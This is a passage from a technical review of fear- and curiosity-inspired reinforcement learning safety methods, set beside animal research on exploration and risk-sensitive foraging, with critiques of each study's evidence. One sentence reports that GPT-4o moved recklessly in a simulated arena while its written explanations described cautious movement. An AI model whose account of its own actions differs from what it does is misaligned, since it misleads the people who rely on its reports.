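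Han and colleagues first tried a standard method that replays surprising experiences more often. The agent learned faster but behaved much as before. They then built a "trauma-inspired safety buffer", which can fill a set share of each training batch with bad experiences and multiplies the penalties in them by 200. In short runs of 5,000 steps, a share of 50% worked best. The longer experiments relied mainly on the larger penalties, which made the agent take more varied routes and keep closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait.

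This multiplication is equivalent to setting a larger penalty. An agent that learns only from its buffer can't distinguish a penalty of −1 multiplied by 200 from one the designer set to −200. A trip is worth making if the chance of capture is below 50% when the penalty is −1, or below 1 in 201 (about 0.5%) when it is −200. The comparison with trauma may explain where the idea came from, but any designer could get the same effect by changing one number in the reward.

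To produce waiting, Han and colleagues changed the learning target:

target = r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a)]

π(s′) is the action the policy would choose next. Var is the variance of the estimated values of 400 sampled actions, according to five networks, and α sets the size of the penalty. The variance rises sharply when the robot appears, because some moves then lead to safety and others to capture. The agent therefore learns to avoid positions where a wrong move would be costly.

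A penalty on variance can miss dangerous positions. If three possible moves are worth 1, 0 and −1, the variance is 0.67. If all three lead to certain capture, each is worth −1 and the variance is zero, so the hopeless position gets no extra penalty. (Disagreement between the five networks would add some variance in both cases.) The penalty can still work because an agent usually has to pass through positions where its choice matters before it reaches a hopeless one. Penalising all unpredictable states instead worked less well. When Han and colleagues tried this, the agent didn't wait and lost some of its more varied routes.

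The agent with both changes moved much more like a mouse, but Han and colleagues don't report how often the robot caught it, so there is no evidence that it became safer. The 86.1% overlap measures only whether the agent and mice visited the same places, not how often or in what order. Han and colleagues also used the best version of each agent, and their data for the cautious agent came from two agents with different values of α, which could make its coverage look wider. They describe the training as unstable and the method as a proof of concept.

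An algorithm trained only on recordings of the mice reproduced their waiting, which suggests that mouse-like behaviour doesn't require a fear mechanism. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, crossed the simulated arena as recklessly as the standard agent, even though its written explanations described cautious movement.

### Learning fear from a warning

An agent that must die to learn fear is of little use outside a simulator. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent fear in advance, as a parent warns a child about a hot stove. The agent has to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. If it steps into the street, the episode ends without a penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that it did something wrong.

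Before training, a memory network studied 38 short sequences in which the agent approached the street and 38 in which it moved some other way. Each sequence lasted three steps. During training, the network compared the agent's last few views with these examples, and gave it a negative intrinsic reward when the match with the dangerous ones exceeded a threshold. The agent learned by PPO, a standard RL method. Episodes could last up to 150 steps:

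| Agent | Average episode length | Average reward from the task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The agent whose fear signal responded to single images died sooner than the agent with no fear signal. Its fear never switched off and subtracted about 0.49 from its reward at each step, so surviving all 150 steps would have meant losing about 73 points. Stepping into the street was the quickest way to end the punishment. A fear signal therefore has to distinguish being near a danger from moving towards it, or the penalty for dying has to exceed the total fear penalty for a full episode. Using sequences of images helped with that distinction, because the same view of a street can occur while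 the agent approaches it or retreats from it.

With the two lower thresholds, the agent survived somewhat longer than a plain PPO agent but almost never reached the goal. Its average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy. Surviving without finding the goal is another example of the avoidance trap, and the agent had no separate drive to explore.

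Sanchez and colleagues liken the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people fear too many things. The results support this only weakly, because the middle threshold produced the longest episodes. Any alarm that goes off too easily would also make an agent avoid too much, whatever its biological inspiration. A plain image classifier trained on the same 76 examples would have been a useful comparison. The averages include the training episodes, so the longer episodes reflect some reduction in harm during learning, but someone had to know about the street and lead the agent up to it 38 times.

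### Wider safety margins after a surprise

Even an agent that knows where the dangers are can get into trouble when its own movements change. A shield prevents this only as long as it can predict where each action leads. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) let the shield's safety margin grow with its prediction error:

δ = |actual position − predicted position|

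The shield then blocks any move predicted to end within a distance δ of a known hazard. This margin returns to zero once an updated model has predicted every move correctly for 800 steps.

The test environment was Frozen Lake, a grid of 100 squares with 16 holes. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square. Then the ice became slippery, and each action moved the robot two squares. An outdated shield would approve a move to a square next to a hole, and the robot would slide into the hole. After the first slide, δ becomes 1 and the shield rejects all squares directly beside a hole. The robot may still slide one square too far, but it stops short of the hole.

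Over 50 trials, including the training period, ordinary Q-learning reached unsafe states 0.772% of the time, the shield alone 0.0156% and Fear Field 0.00179%. Fear Field had no accidents in 60% of the trials. However, the Fear Field agent took longer to settle on a new route, and in 2 of the 50 trials it never settled on one after the ice returned to normal.

This is one of the cleaner comparisons, because the baseline used the same shield and differed only in the margin. It supports the principle behind the flexible fear weight, that surprise should raise caution, but it doesn't show that the margin has to be flexible. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues didn't test a permanent margin of one square, which would have protected the robot even on its first slide, before Fear Field has anything to react to, though it might have blocked useful routes all the time. The shield also needs the locations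 of all the holes from the start, so Fear Field adjusts caution around known dangers and can't discover new ones.

### Fear and curiosity in driving agents

Self-driving vehicles have become a common test for fear signals. He, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced FNI-RL in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*. This agent, inspired by the amygdala, learns against an adversary that tries to make it as fearful as possible. Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) combined fear with curiosity in *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*. Their model restricts the policy where it estimates a hazard and encourages the vehicle to explore unknown areas. It also chooses which past experiences to replay according to how threatening and unfamiliar they are. The team reports faster learning and higher success rates in simulation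 and on a real vehicle.

The most detailed results come from a later system, SAGE, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented in August in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. SAGE calculates fear from the predicted probability of a safety violation, ĉ, and the uncertainty of its predictions, σ̂:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

When F exceeds a threshold τ, an expert takes the controls. The agent later imitates what the expert did, giving more weight to actions that it estimates are better than its own. The threshold depends on curiosity, C, which is the size of the agent's recent prediction errors:

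τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min)

ρ converts curiosity to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose β is 0.5, ĉ is 0.4 and σ̂ is 0.8, so fear is 0.6, and the threshold can vary between 0.4 and 0.8. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.7 and the agent keeps control. On an unfamiliar one with ρ = 0.75, it is 0.5 and the expert takes over.

"Curiosity" here makes the agent more cautious about unfamiliar situations, which a biologist would probably call neophobia. The uncertainty term, which Hu and colleagues treat as epistemic, is closer to aleatoric uncertainty because they calculate it by averaging the random variation that each of several networks predicts. SOOPER instead measures how much its networks disagree, which is a better guide to what an agent doesn't know.

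SAGE also uses fear as a constraint on learning, with methods that don't depend on biology. It limits average fear with a Lagrange multiplier, the same way constrained RL limits average cost. After an actual violation, it applies a penalty large enough that the best unsafe trajectory ranks no higher than the worst safe one. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a multiplier of 1 and a crash that becomes unavoidable ten steps before it happens, that penalty is about 11.7.

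In one test, Hu and colleagues took recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and created adversarial versions in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously. They report these collision rates on 100 scenarios not used for training:

| Method | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC (standard RL) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| TD3 (standard RL) | 20.6% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
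| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE's advantage is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fear signal. SAGE also learned from an expert policy that Hu and colleagues had already trained, while SAC and TD3 did not. The task's reward subtracted only 1 point for a collision, the same amount the agent earned for one unit of progress along the road, though a crash may also end the trip early. A tuned penalty might have improved SAC considerably. The comparison included no standard constrained RL algorithm.

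The expert matters even more in another test, which switched the agents to an unfamiliar route after 1,000 episodes. Hu and colleagues found that SAGE had fewer collisions during training after the switch than the other agents. But its expert for the second route was a policy that had already learned to drive that route. SAGE could avoid some crashes because the expert had probably already had similar ones in its own training, and SAGE's results don't include those.

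Tests on a small real robot provide a fairer comparison, since one of the baselines, HG-DAgger, also learns from expert interventions. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials across four obstacle courses, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger and 47 for SAC. These results suggest that SAGE's advantage doesn't come only from access to an expert, but they don't show whether the fear signal, the weighted imitation or the larger penalty is responsible. SAGE's true failure rate could also still be nearly 4%, even with no failures in 80 trials.

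### Removing the fear term

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removes the fear signal from a simulated car at busy junctions, leaving everything else in place, to test whether the signal makes a difference. The full system predicts how the traffic will develop and calculates fear from the predicted chance of a collision and the uncertainty of the prediction. A long-term policy controls the car when fear is mild, and an emergency policy for sudden braking takes over when fear is strong.

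The long-term policy also has a fear cost for each action. Rong and colleagues argue that FNI-RL's fear depends too much on the current state, so it can't properly distinguish actions that would worsen the situation from actions that would improve it. Their version predicts the consequences of each action.

With the fear cost, the long-term policy alone finished 97.8% of episodes at the simplest junction without a collision, compared with 96.7% when the fear cost was removed. This is a difference of about 10 versus 15 collisions over three rounds of 150 episodes, which could easily be due to chance. The fear cost had a clearer effect on average reward, which was 99 with it and 88 without. Removing the imagined traffic from the full system reduced safety more, raising collisions from about 6 to 21 in 450 episodes, because the system then chose between its two policies almost at random.

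The system therefore seems to get more of its safety from predicting danger early and choosing the right response than from the added fear cost. A constrained RL agent with the same predictions and emergency policy might do just as well. Rong and colleagues' ablation can't rule this out because it removes the fear cost without substituting a tuned ordinary cost.

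## Curiosity: what draws animals and agents to the unknown

Fear helped the simulated walker stay out of the street, but it gave the walker no reason to head for its goal. Animals also have a drive to investigate, even with no food, water or other outside reward to gain. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation.

### Exploring without an outside reward

Harry Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" to describe rhesus monkeys that kept playing with mechanical puzzles without any reward. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, monkeys rewarded for playing later played less of their own accord. Rats will even accept pain to explore. Blaser and Heyser (2015), in *Spontaneous object recognition*, describe an experiment in which rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a maze containing new objects.

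Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, measured how much time mice spend exploring. They connected each mouse's home cage to a dark labyrinth with 64 dead ends and left the animal alone for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could get a drop of water at one of the dead ends, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others had food and water at home and no reward in the maze. The researchers excluded one of these because it hardly entered the maze. The other nine spent 44% of the night there, almost as much as the thirsty mice (47%).

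The mice without a reward explored for 95% of their time in the maze, and the thirsty ones for 84%. These figures are slightly high because Rosenberg and colleagues counted everything except direct walks to the water or the exit as exploring, and the mice sometimes stopped to groom or nap. Still, the mice searched well. They needed about 83 visits to see half of the dead ends, whether or not they were thirsty, while a perfect searcher would need 32 and a random walker about 139. They relied mainly on simple habits, such as going forward and alternating left and right turns. A simulated walker with four such habits was about 87% as efficient as the mice, although it remembered only its last move.

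The mice were most likely to enter the maze just after coming home, and the rate fell to a quarter over the next minute. If curiosity worked like hunger, a bout of exploring should have satisfied it for a while. The result also fits poorly with Shen and colleagues' planning model, whose draining bonus is lowest after a visit. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the mice may have gone home briefly to check that the way out was still open.

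Exploring seems to help animals later. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, tested mice in a reconfigurable labyrinth. Their modelling suggests that mice learn much of the layout before they find any reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could still learn the task, but started later because they explored less efficiently.

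It is less clear that exploring is a goal of its own. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, reanalysed the thirsty mice's paths and inferred three goals: water, home and exploration. Their model predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier one. But they chose the number of goals themselves, and the "exploration" goal has no particular target, so it may just cover the movements that the other two don't explain.

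Rats are also curious about changes to a place they know. In *Behavioural Response to the Environmental Changes of Various Types*, Pisula, Modlinska and Chrzanowska (2019) let 13 rats visit a chamber for seven minutes a day, where they could stay in a small transport box or come out. After seven days, the researchers added two wooden tunnels to the two already on one side. The rats then spent more time touching the tunnels on that side (168 seconds, up from 70) and less time touching those on the other side (47 seconds, down from 81).

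Adding tunnels also gave the rats more to touch, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. Rats in another group, which had four tunnels on each side from the start, touched those on one side for only about 88 seconds. Change alone doesn't explain it either, since removing two tunnels had no clear effect in a group of 17 rats. Interest in novelty should also wear off, yet contact had risen to 188 seconds on the third day with the new tunnels. Pisula and colleagues think that rats respond to what an object lets them do, and a tunnel gives them somewhere to hide.

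### Novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress

"Curiosity" can refer to at least four different signals, and each one leads a learner to different places.

| Signal | Typical formula | What the learner seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log(share of past visits that went to this state) | States it has seldom visited |
| Surprise | −log P(next state, given this state and action) | Actions with unpredictable results |
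| Information gain | KL(new belief, old belief) | Places where it is unsure how the world works |
| Learning progress | earlier prediction error − recent prediction error | Activities it is getting better at |

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a set of probabilities has shifted.

Something can be surprising without being novel, like the object from the home cage that Akiti and colleagues put into the arena. *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty guided where people explored, while surprise changed how fast they learned, much as it does in the Pearce-Hall rule.

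A button that plays one of two tones with equal probability illustrates the difference between surprise and information gain. Each press carries 1 bit of surprise, however often the learner presses, because the next tone can't be predicted. If the learner starts with no idea how often each tone comes up, the first press brings an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits. By the 101st press, this has dropped to 0.007 bits. Learning progress also falls to about zero, since the learner's predictions stop improving.

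Real curiosity probably combines several motives. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people explore learnable sequences with different amounts of noise, and found that both expected learning progress and novelty contributed to their exploration. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) found that monkeys searched for cues about a coming reward even though looking earned them nothing. The monkeys wanted to reduce their uncertainty, but they also liked looking at cues that signalled a good outcome.

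### Exploration bonuses and the noise problem

The simplest way to make an RL agent curious is to count its visits and add a bonus to its reward:

r + β/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, and β sets the strength of the curiosity. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average of n noisy samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus roughly tracks how wrong the agent's estimate could still be. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) describe a similar method that adds some random noise to the optimistic score μ + kσ, the reverse of SafeOpt's rule.

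Counting doesn't work when the states are camera images, because no two images are ever quite the same. One solution is a density model, which estimates how common similar images have been. Another is to reward the agent for its own prediction errors. *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture* gives a widely used version, which comes from Pathak and colleagues:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

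The features are a neural network's summary of the next image, and η scales the curiosity bonus. The bonus is large where the agent predicts the features badly and shrinks as its predictions improve.

Surprise never fades if the agent can't learn to predict what it sees. In the "noisy TV" problem, a maze contains a television showing random pictures, and an agent that seeks surprise may sit in front of it forever. Counting visits doesn't solve this if every picture counts as a new state. An agent that seeks information gain eventually stops watching because it can't learn anything more from the noise. Engineers approximate information gain with learning progress or with the disagreement between several networks, which SOOPER uses as its bonus. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes recent agents that combine such signals with learned world models.

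People have the noisy TV problem too. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had 57 people click through a network of images five times, each time to find one of three goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. One image led to a set of 50 others with random links between them. Two of the goals were practically unreachable, so everyone found the same one each time, but its value differed between people.

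Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking. They kept exploring the random images, and their searches got no shorter over the next four rounds. Some people who already had the 4-franc goal also kept going back, though there was nothing better to find. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of people's choices. The novelty-seeking model explained them better than models based on information gain, surprise or no intrinsic reward. By the last round, that model predicted more than 60% of choices, compared with 33% by chance.

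A count bonus shows why novelty can be so distracting here. After 200 visits spread evenly over the 50 random images, each image has had only four and still earns a bonus of 0.5, while an image on the main path with 100 visits earns 0.1. These people lost only time on the detour, so the experiment can't show whether danger would have stopped them.

Artificial agents can also miss real changes. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), mice touched a small ball sooner when researchers added it to a box they had already explored for ten minutes than when it was there from the start. Dreamer, an RL agent that learns a model of its surroundings and trains inside that model, was slower to touch an object added later than one present from the start. When the researchers made Dreamer retrain more often on unfamiliar and badly predicted experiences, it became about equally quick in both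 settings, but it still didn't reach the added object sooner, as the mice had.

### Dopamine and the novelty bonus

Dopamine neurons respond to new things as well as to rewards, and a popular explanation is that the brain adds a novelty bonus much like the ones in RL. The best behavioural evidence comes from *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008). Fifteen people chose repeatedly among four landscape photographs, each with its own fixed chance of paying £1. They had seen half of the photographs beforehand, without the payoffs, so the new ones were no better and no more uncertain than the familiar ones.

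People's choices nevertheless fitted a starting value of 41 pence for a new photograph and 37 for a familiar one, a bonus of about 4 pence. Activity in the ventral striatum followed this bonus, more strongly in people whose choices showed a larger one. But such brain scans can't identify dopamine as the cause. Individual bonuses ranged from −17% to +53% of a familiar photograph's value, so novelty put some people off.

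Recordings in mice by Menegas and colleagues don't fit this account well. New odours triggered dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum but not in the ventral striatum, where a reward bonus should appear. The researchers argue that novelty responses are better treated separately from the reward prediction error. If so, some responses that looked like a reward bonus may have been warning signals.

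A newer study complicates this division. In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in part of the ventral striatum while mice received foot shocks. Dopamine rose when an expected shock didn't come. This is weak evidence for a novelty signal, because a missing shock is also better than expected and should raise an ordinary reward prediction error. But dopamine also rose when the researchers introduced an unfamiliar light or tone, and the effect carried over to later cues and shocks.

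The threat of shock doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Menegas and colleagues saw no ventral response even to new odours that came before an air puff. The stimuli may matter, since a tone of 85 decibels is more intrusive than a smell. The methods also differed, with Menegas and colleagues measuring the activity of dopamine fibres and Kutlu and colleagues measuring dopamine itself.

Wang and colleagues show how a brief burst of dopamine in response to novelty could supply the uncertainty bonus in their formula. Their simulated learner explores efficiently, and the model fits people's choices about as well as more idealised models do. This makes a dopamine bonus plausible but doesn't show that the brain has one. An artificial agent could use novelty to raise both a bonus and an estimate of threat, as Shen and colleagues' simulated mice do.

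### Why curiosity alone is dangerous

A count bonus is the same whether the agent has seldom visited a place because it is far away or because going there is fatal. An agent that has no other reward and always goes to the least-visited place will visit every place about equally often. If it is reset after each fall, rather than being stopped by the first, it will have walked off a cliff about 100 times by the time it has visited each safe place 100 times.

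An agent that plans ahead has some reason to be careful, because death ends all future bonuses. If it still earns a bonus of 0.1 per step in familiar places and the discount factor is 0.99, staying alive is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. That is more than the single bonus of 1 for visiting the bottom of the cliff, so the agent won't jump. But the bonuses shrink as the agent explores. After 40,000 visits to each familiar place, the bonus is only 0.005 per step, and staying alive is worth 0.5. The agent would now jump, even if it knew that the fall was fatal.

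Seeking information instead of novelty keeps an agent from getting stuck on the noisy TV, but not from going over the cliff. For example, an agent might find two kinds of berry, each either always deadly or always harmless. If the first kind has a 1% chance of being deadly, eating one gives an expected 0.08 bits of information. If the second has a 50% chance, eating one gives a full bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield, so an agent that cared only about information would eat the second.

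Curiosity therefore needs a separate limit, such as a threat estimate or a constraint on harm. That limit should depend on the environment. Wittmann and colleagues point out that the right amount of novelty-seeking depends on how dangerous the unexplored options are likely to be.

### What restrains curiosity in animals

Unfamiliar surroundings can restrain curiosity. Sheldon (1969), in *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, put rats in a strange environment and let them approach something familiar or something new. They preferred the familiar at first and the new once they were used to the place, but adding more novelty tended to reverse the preference again. A fixed novelty bonus can't produce this pattern, because the bonus would have to shrink, or even turn negative, when too much else is new.

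Shelter probably matters as well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the average mouse was spending half its time in the labyrinth within about four minutes of first entering it. They contrast this with mice in an exposed arena, which took several hours to complete one walk around the edge. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wild rats' wariness of new objects depends on how often their surroundings change. Blaser and Heyser report that wild rats avoid a new object in a familiar place but quickly explore new areas. They don't avoid objects that were already there when they arrived. On rubbish tips, where things move all the time, rats hardly react to traps, and trappers catch them within two hours. Ignoring new objects saves time where most are harmless, but it exposes the rats to the few that are dangerous.

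Hunger is the restraint with the best causal evidence. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) compared nine hungry mice with eight well-fed ones as they met a new object. The hungry mice didn't approach it more often, but they stayed longer and spent more of that time with their tails exposed. Their dopamine response in the tail of the striatum was smaller on average and faded faster over repeated visits.

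Kamath and colleagues then used light to release dopamine there each time a hungry mouse came near the object, and the mouse explored less. When they activated hunger neurons in well-fed mice, the mice explored more and their dopamine response shrank. So hunger seems to increase exploration at least partly by weakening the threat signal. In the labyrinth, by contrast, thirst made almost no difference to how long or how efficiently mice explored. Perhaps bodily needs affect exploration most when fear is limiting it.

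The evidence on refuges is weaker. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice in a new arena learn the shortest route to shelter while they explore, before anything has threatened them. In Rosenberg and colleagues' maze, most mice went all the way to a dead end and then walked straight out, making six correct choices in a row, often by a different route from the one they had taken in. The researchers had expected them to learn the way home through repeated short trips. The mice could therefore get back, as SafeMDP requires, without that practice. But neither experiment compared mice with and without a refuge, so neither shows that a refuge makes mice more curious.

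Age also affects exploration, though the effect is hard to interpret. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* reports that old mice explored a new object much less than young mice in the first minute or two. Once the object was familiar, the two groups explored about equally, so the old mice seem to have been less interested in novelty and not just less active. In a study of 46 adolescent rats, *The Ontogeny of Exploratory Behavior in Male and Female Adolescent Rats* (Lynn and Brown, 2009) found that older adolescents spent more time exploring open or raised areas that rats normally avoid, which could mean they were more curious or less afraid. Greenberg's songbirds, by contrast, grow warier as they mature, so curiosity probably doesn't follow the same schedule in every species.

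## Foraging under risk: hunger, variable rewards and predators

Hungry mice stayed longer beside a strange object than well-fed ones, so an animal's caution depends partly on what it needs. Biologists have studied this in two separate lines of foraging research, which use the word "risk" differently. In the first, risk means variance, and researchers test whether an animal prefers a steady supply of food or an erratic one with the same average. In the second, it means danger, and researchers measure how much food an animal will give up to avoid a predator.

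### The energy budget rule

A small bird can't feed on a winter night, so it has to reach dusk with enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it needs R units, and its reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In 1981, David Stephens used this setting to work out when a bird should gamble. Its chance of surviving the night is

P(reserve > R) = 1 − Φ(z), with z = (R − μ)/σ

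Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so a lower z means a better chance of survival. Suppose the bird can choose between two feeding places with the same mean but different standard deviations. If μ is above R, z is negative, and a smaller σ makes it more negative. If μ is below R, z is positive, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero. The bird should choose the steadier place when it expects to have enough and the more variable place when it doesn't. Biologists call this the energy budget rule.

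With a mean of 9 units, the chances of survival are:

| Energy needed by dusk | Safe option (σ = 1) | Variable option (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 60% |
| 10 | 16% | 40% |

When a bird that needs 10 units gambles, it is seeking variance to reduce its danger. An agent that applied CVaR to its food intake would choose the safe option in both rows, because it would consider only how bad the worst days are, not how much food it needs.

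The table also shows that the bird would do better to cut its needs, if it could, than to gamble. If it needed 8 units instead of 10, the safe option would give it an 84% chance of meeting its needs, about twice what it gets from the gamble. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes rufous hummingbirds doing something like this when they lower their metabolic rate and become torpid on cold mountain nights.

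### Caraco's juncos

In 1980, Thomas Caraco and two colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, switched from a steady food reward to a variable one when they could no longer expect enough food for the day. Caraco then tested a related species in more detail in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981). Four birds repeatedly chose between a fixed number of millet seeds and a variable number with the same average, such as four seeds every time versus an equal chance of none or eight.

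A junco in these conditions ate about 765 seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes and needed another 602 over the rest of the day. For the positive budget, Caraco withheld food for one hour and then supplied 120 seeds an hour, for a total of 900 by lights-out. For the negative budget, he withheld food for four hours and then supplied 60 seeds an hour, for a total of 270. The balanced budget provided about 585.

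| Budget | Experiments | Preferred constant | No clear preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The rule predicts this switch, and the result is unusually clear. A later experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, which Bateson considers the best demonstration, changed the temperature instead of the food supply. The birds chose between three seeds and a gamble that gave either none or six. They preferred the gamble at 1 °C, when three seeds per trial weren't enough to maintain their weight, and the fixed three seeds at 19 °C, when three were enough.

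Oddly, though, gambling in the 1981 experiment could hardly have balanced the birds' budget when it was negative or left them short when it was positive. On the negative budget, a bird that chose none-or-eight all day and won every time would have collected 540 seeds, still short of the 602 it needed. On the positive budget, a bird that always chose the most variable reward, none or ten seeds, would have made about 180 choices. Its total would have averaged 900 seeds with a standard deviation of about 67, so its chance of falling short was less than 1 in 100,000.

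So the juncos probably weren't calculating their chances of reaching the day's total. They may have used a simpler rule, such as gambling when hungry, which would work in the wild if hungry birds there often face a few large gambles instead of many small ones. (The requirement was also an amount that kept their weight constant, so a bird that missed it for one day would not necessarily have died.)

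### A gradual version of the rule

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, argue that researchers have tested the rule too strictly. It identifies the better option but doesn't show how much better that option is. They propose measuring the strength of selection for gambling by the difference in survival:

Δf = P(survival with the variable option) − P(survival with the constant option)

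The next table applies the same idea to the two feeding places above, with a requirement of 10 units.

| Expected reserve at dusk | Safe option | Variable option | Effect of gambling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2% | +2 |
| 6 | 0% | 16% | +16 |
| 9 | 16% | 40% | +24 |
| 11 | 84% | 60% | −24 |
| 14 | 100% | 84% | −16 |
| 18 | 100% | 98% | −2 |

The choice matters most to a bird near the threshold, because a bird far from it will almost certainly live or die whichever option it takes. Evolution would have had little reason to give animals a strong preference at either extreme. Lim and colleagues conclude that experiments in which well-fed or badly starved animals showed no preference don't count against the rule. They also point out that failures to support the rule tend to involve larger species, which can survive a night without eating.

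This is a reasonable correction, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because Lim and colleagues accept any preference as compatible with their rule when selection is weak, even one that contradicts its prediction. A fair test would have to place animals close to the threshold and check whether their preferences are strongest there. The juncos don't fit that pattern, since their preferences were weakest on the balanced budget and strongest on the negative one, where gambling could not have made up the shortfall.

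### How often animals follow the rule

Bateson describes a review of 59 studies in 28 species of insects, fish, birds and mammals. Most of the studies found that animals either preferred or avoided variable rewards. Theory predicts that this preference changes with an animal's energy budget, but the evidence for that is weaker. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that a 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found the predicted change in only 10 of 35 studies that varied the energy budget. Two experiments that changed how much starlings ate found no effect on their preferences.

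Houston and Rosenström also point out that animals' choices don't follow the order the rule predicts. Suppose a bird needs six more seeds and has two choices left, each between two seeds and a gamble on none or four. If it gambles and wins, it needs only two more, so it should switch to the safe option. If it loses, its budget is worse, so under the rule it has no reason to stop gambling. Rats, however, are very likely to gamble again after a win. Monkeys and people often repeat the gamble after a win and switch after a loss.

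Preferences also vary with the situation. Rhesus macaques usually gamble in laboratory tests but avoid variable rewards when they forage in a large enclosure. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred the variable option, while unrelated subordinates preferred the steady one. Gorillas and orangutans gambled when a reward was under one of several cups but were indifferent when a single cup held a reward with the same probability.

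Two studies from 2025 give the rule limited support. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* (Banerjee and Thaker, 2025), 46 lizards chose between a dish with two mealworms and a dish with either none or four. About half could feed every day, and the others went 48 hours without food between test days. The lizards that could feed daily chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. The hungry lizards chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times. Each group therefore chose its preferred dish about 57% of the time, a much weaker preference than the juncos had. Banerjee and Thaker didn't measure energy budgets, and the two groups' changes in body mass were similar. The results show that hunger shifted the lizards' preference, but not that the constant dish would have given the hungry lizards less food than they needed.

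Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let four rats move between two arenas where the food gradually ran down. One arena delivered single pellets, and the other, more variable arena delivered pairs half as often. When moving between arenas took 5 seconds, the rats spent less time in the variable one. When it took 30 seconds, and they earned about an eighth less food, they spent equal time in both. Garcia and Wikenheiser say this contradicts the energy budget rule, but the direction seems to fit it, since the rats became less averse to variance when food was scarcer. The evidence is weak either way, because the rats received extra food outside the task and so were in no danger of starving, and because the variable arena differed in the timing of its pellets as well as their number.

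### More than one threshold

Part of the trouble may be that real animals need more than to survive the night. Houston and Rosenström discuss a model with two thresholds, one for survival and a higher one for reproduction. Suppose survival alone is worth 5, survival with immediate reproduction is worth 7, and death is worth 0. An animal has three options with the same average yield:

- the constant option always secures survival, and is worth 5
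- a moderate gamble brings either survival alone or survival with reproduction, and is worth (5 + 7)/2 = 6
- a large gamble brings either death or survival with reproduction, and is worth (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5

The animal should take the moderate gamble even though it could be sure of surviving without it. This could explain why wild rufous hummingbirds preferred flowers whose rewards varied by an intermediate amount. The risk of dying from other causes favors gambling even more. An animal that a hawk may catch tomorrow has less reason to wait for a safe chance to breed, so gambling can be the better choice even when food is plentiful.

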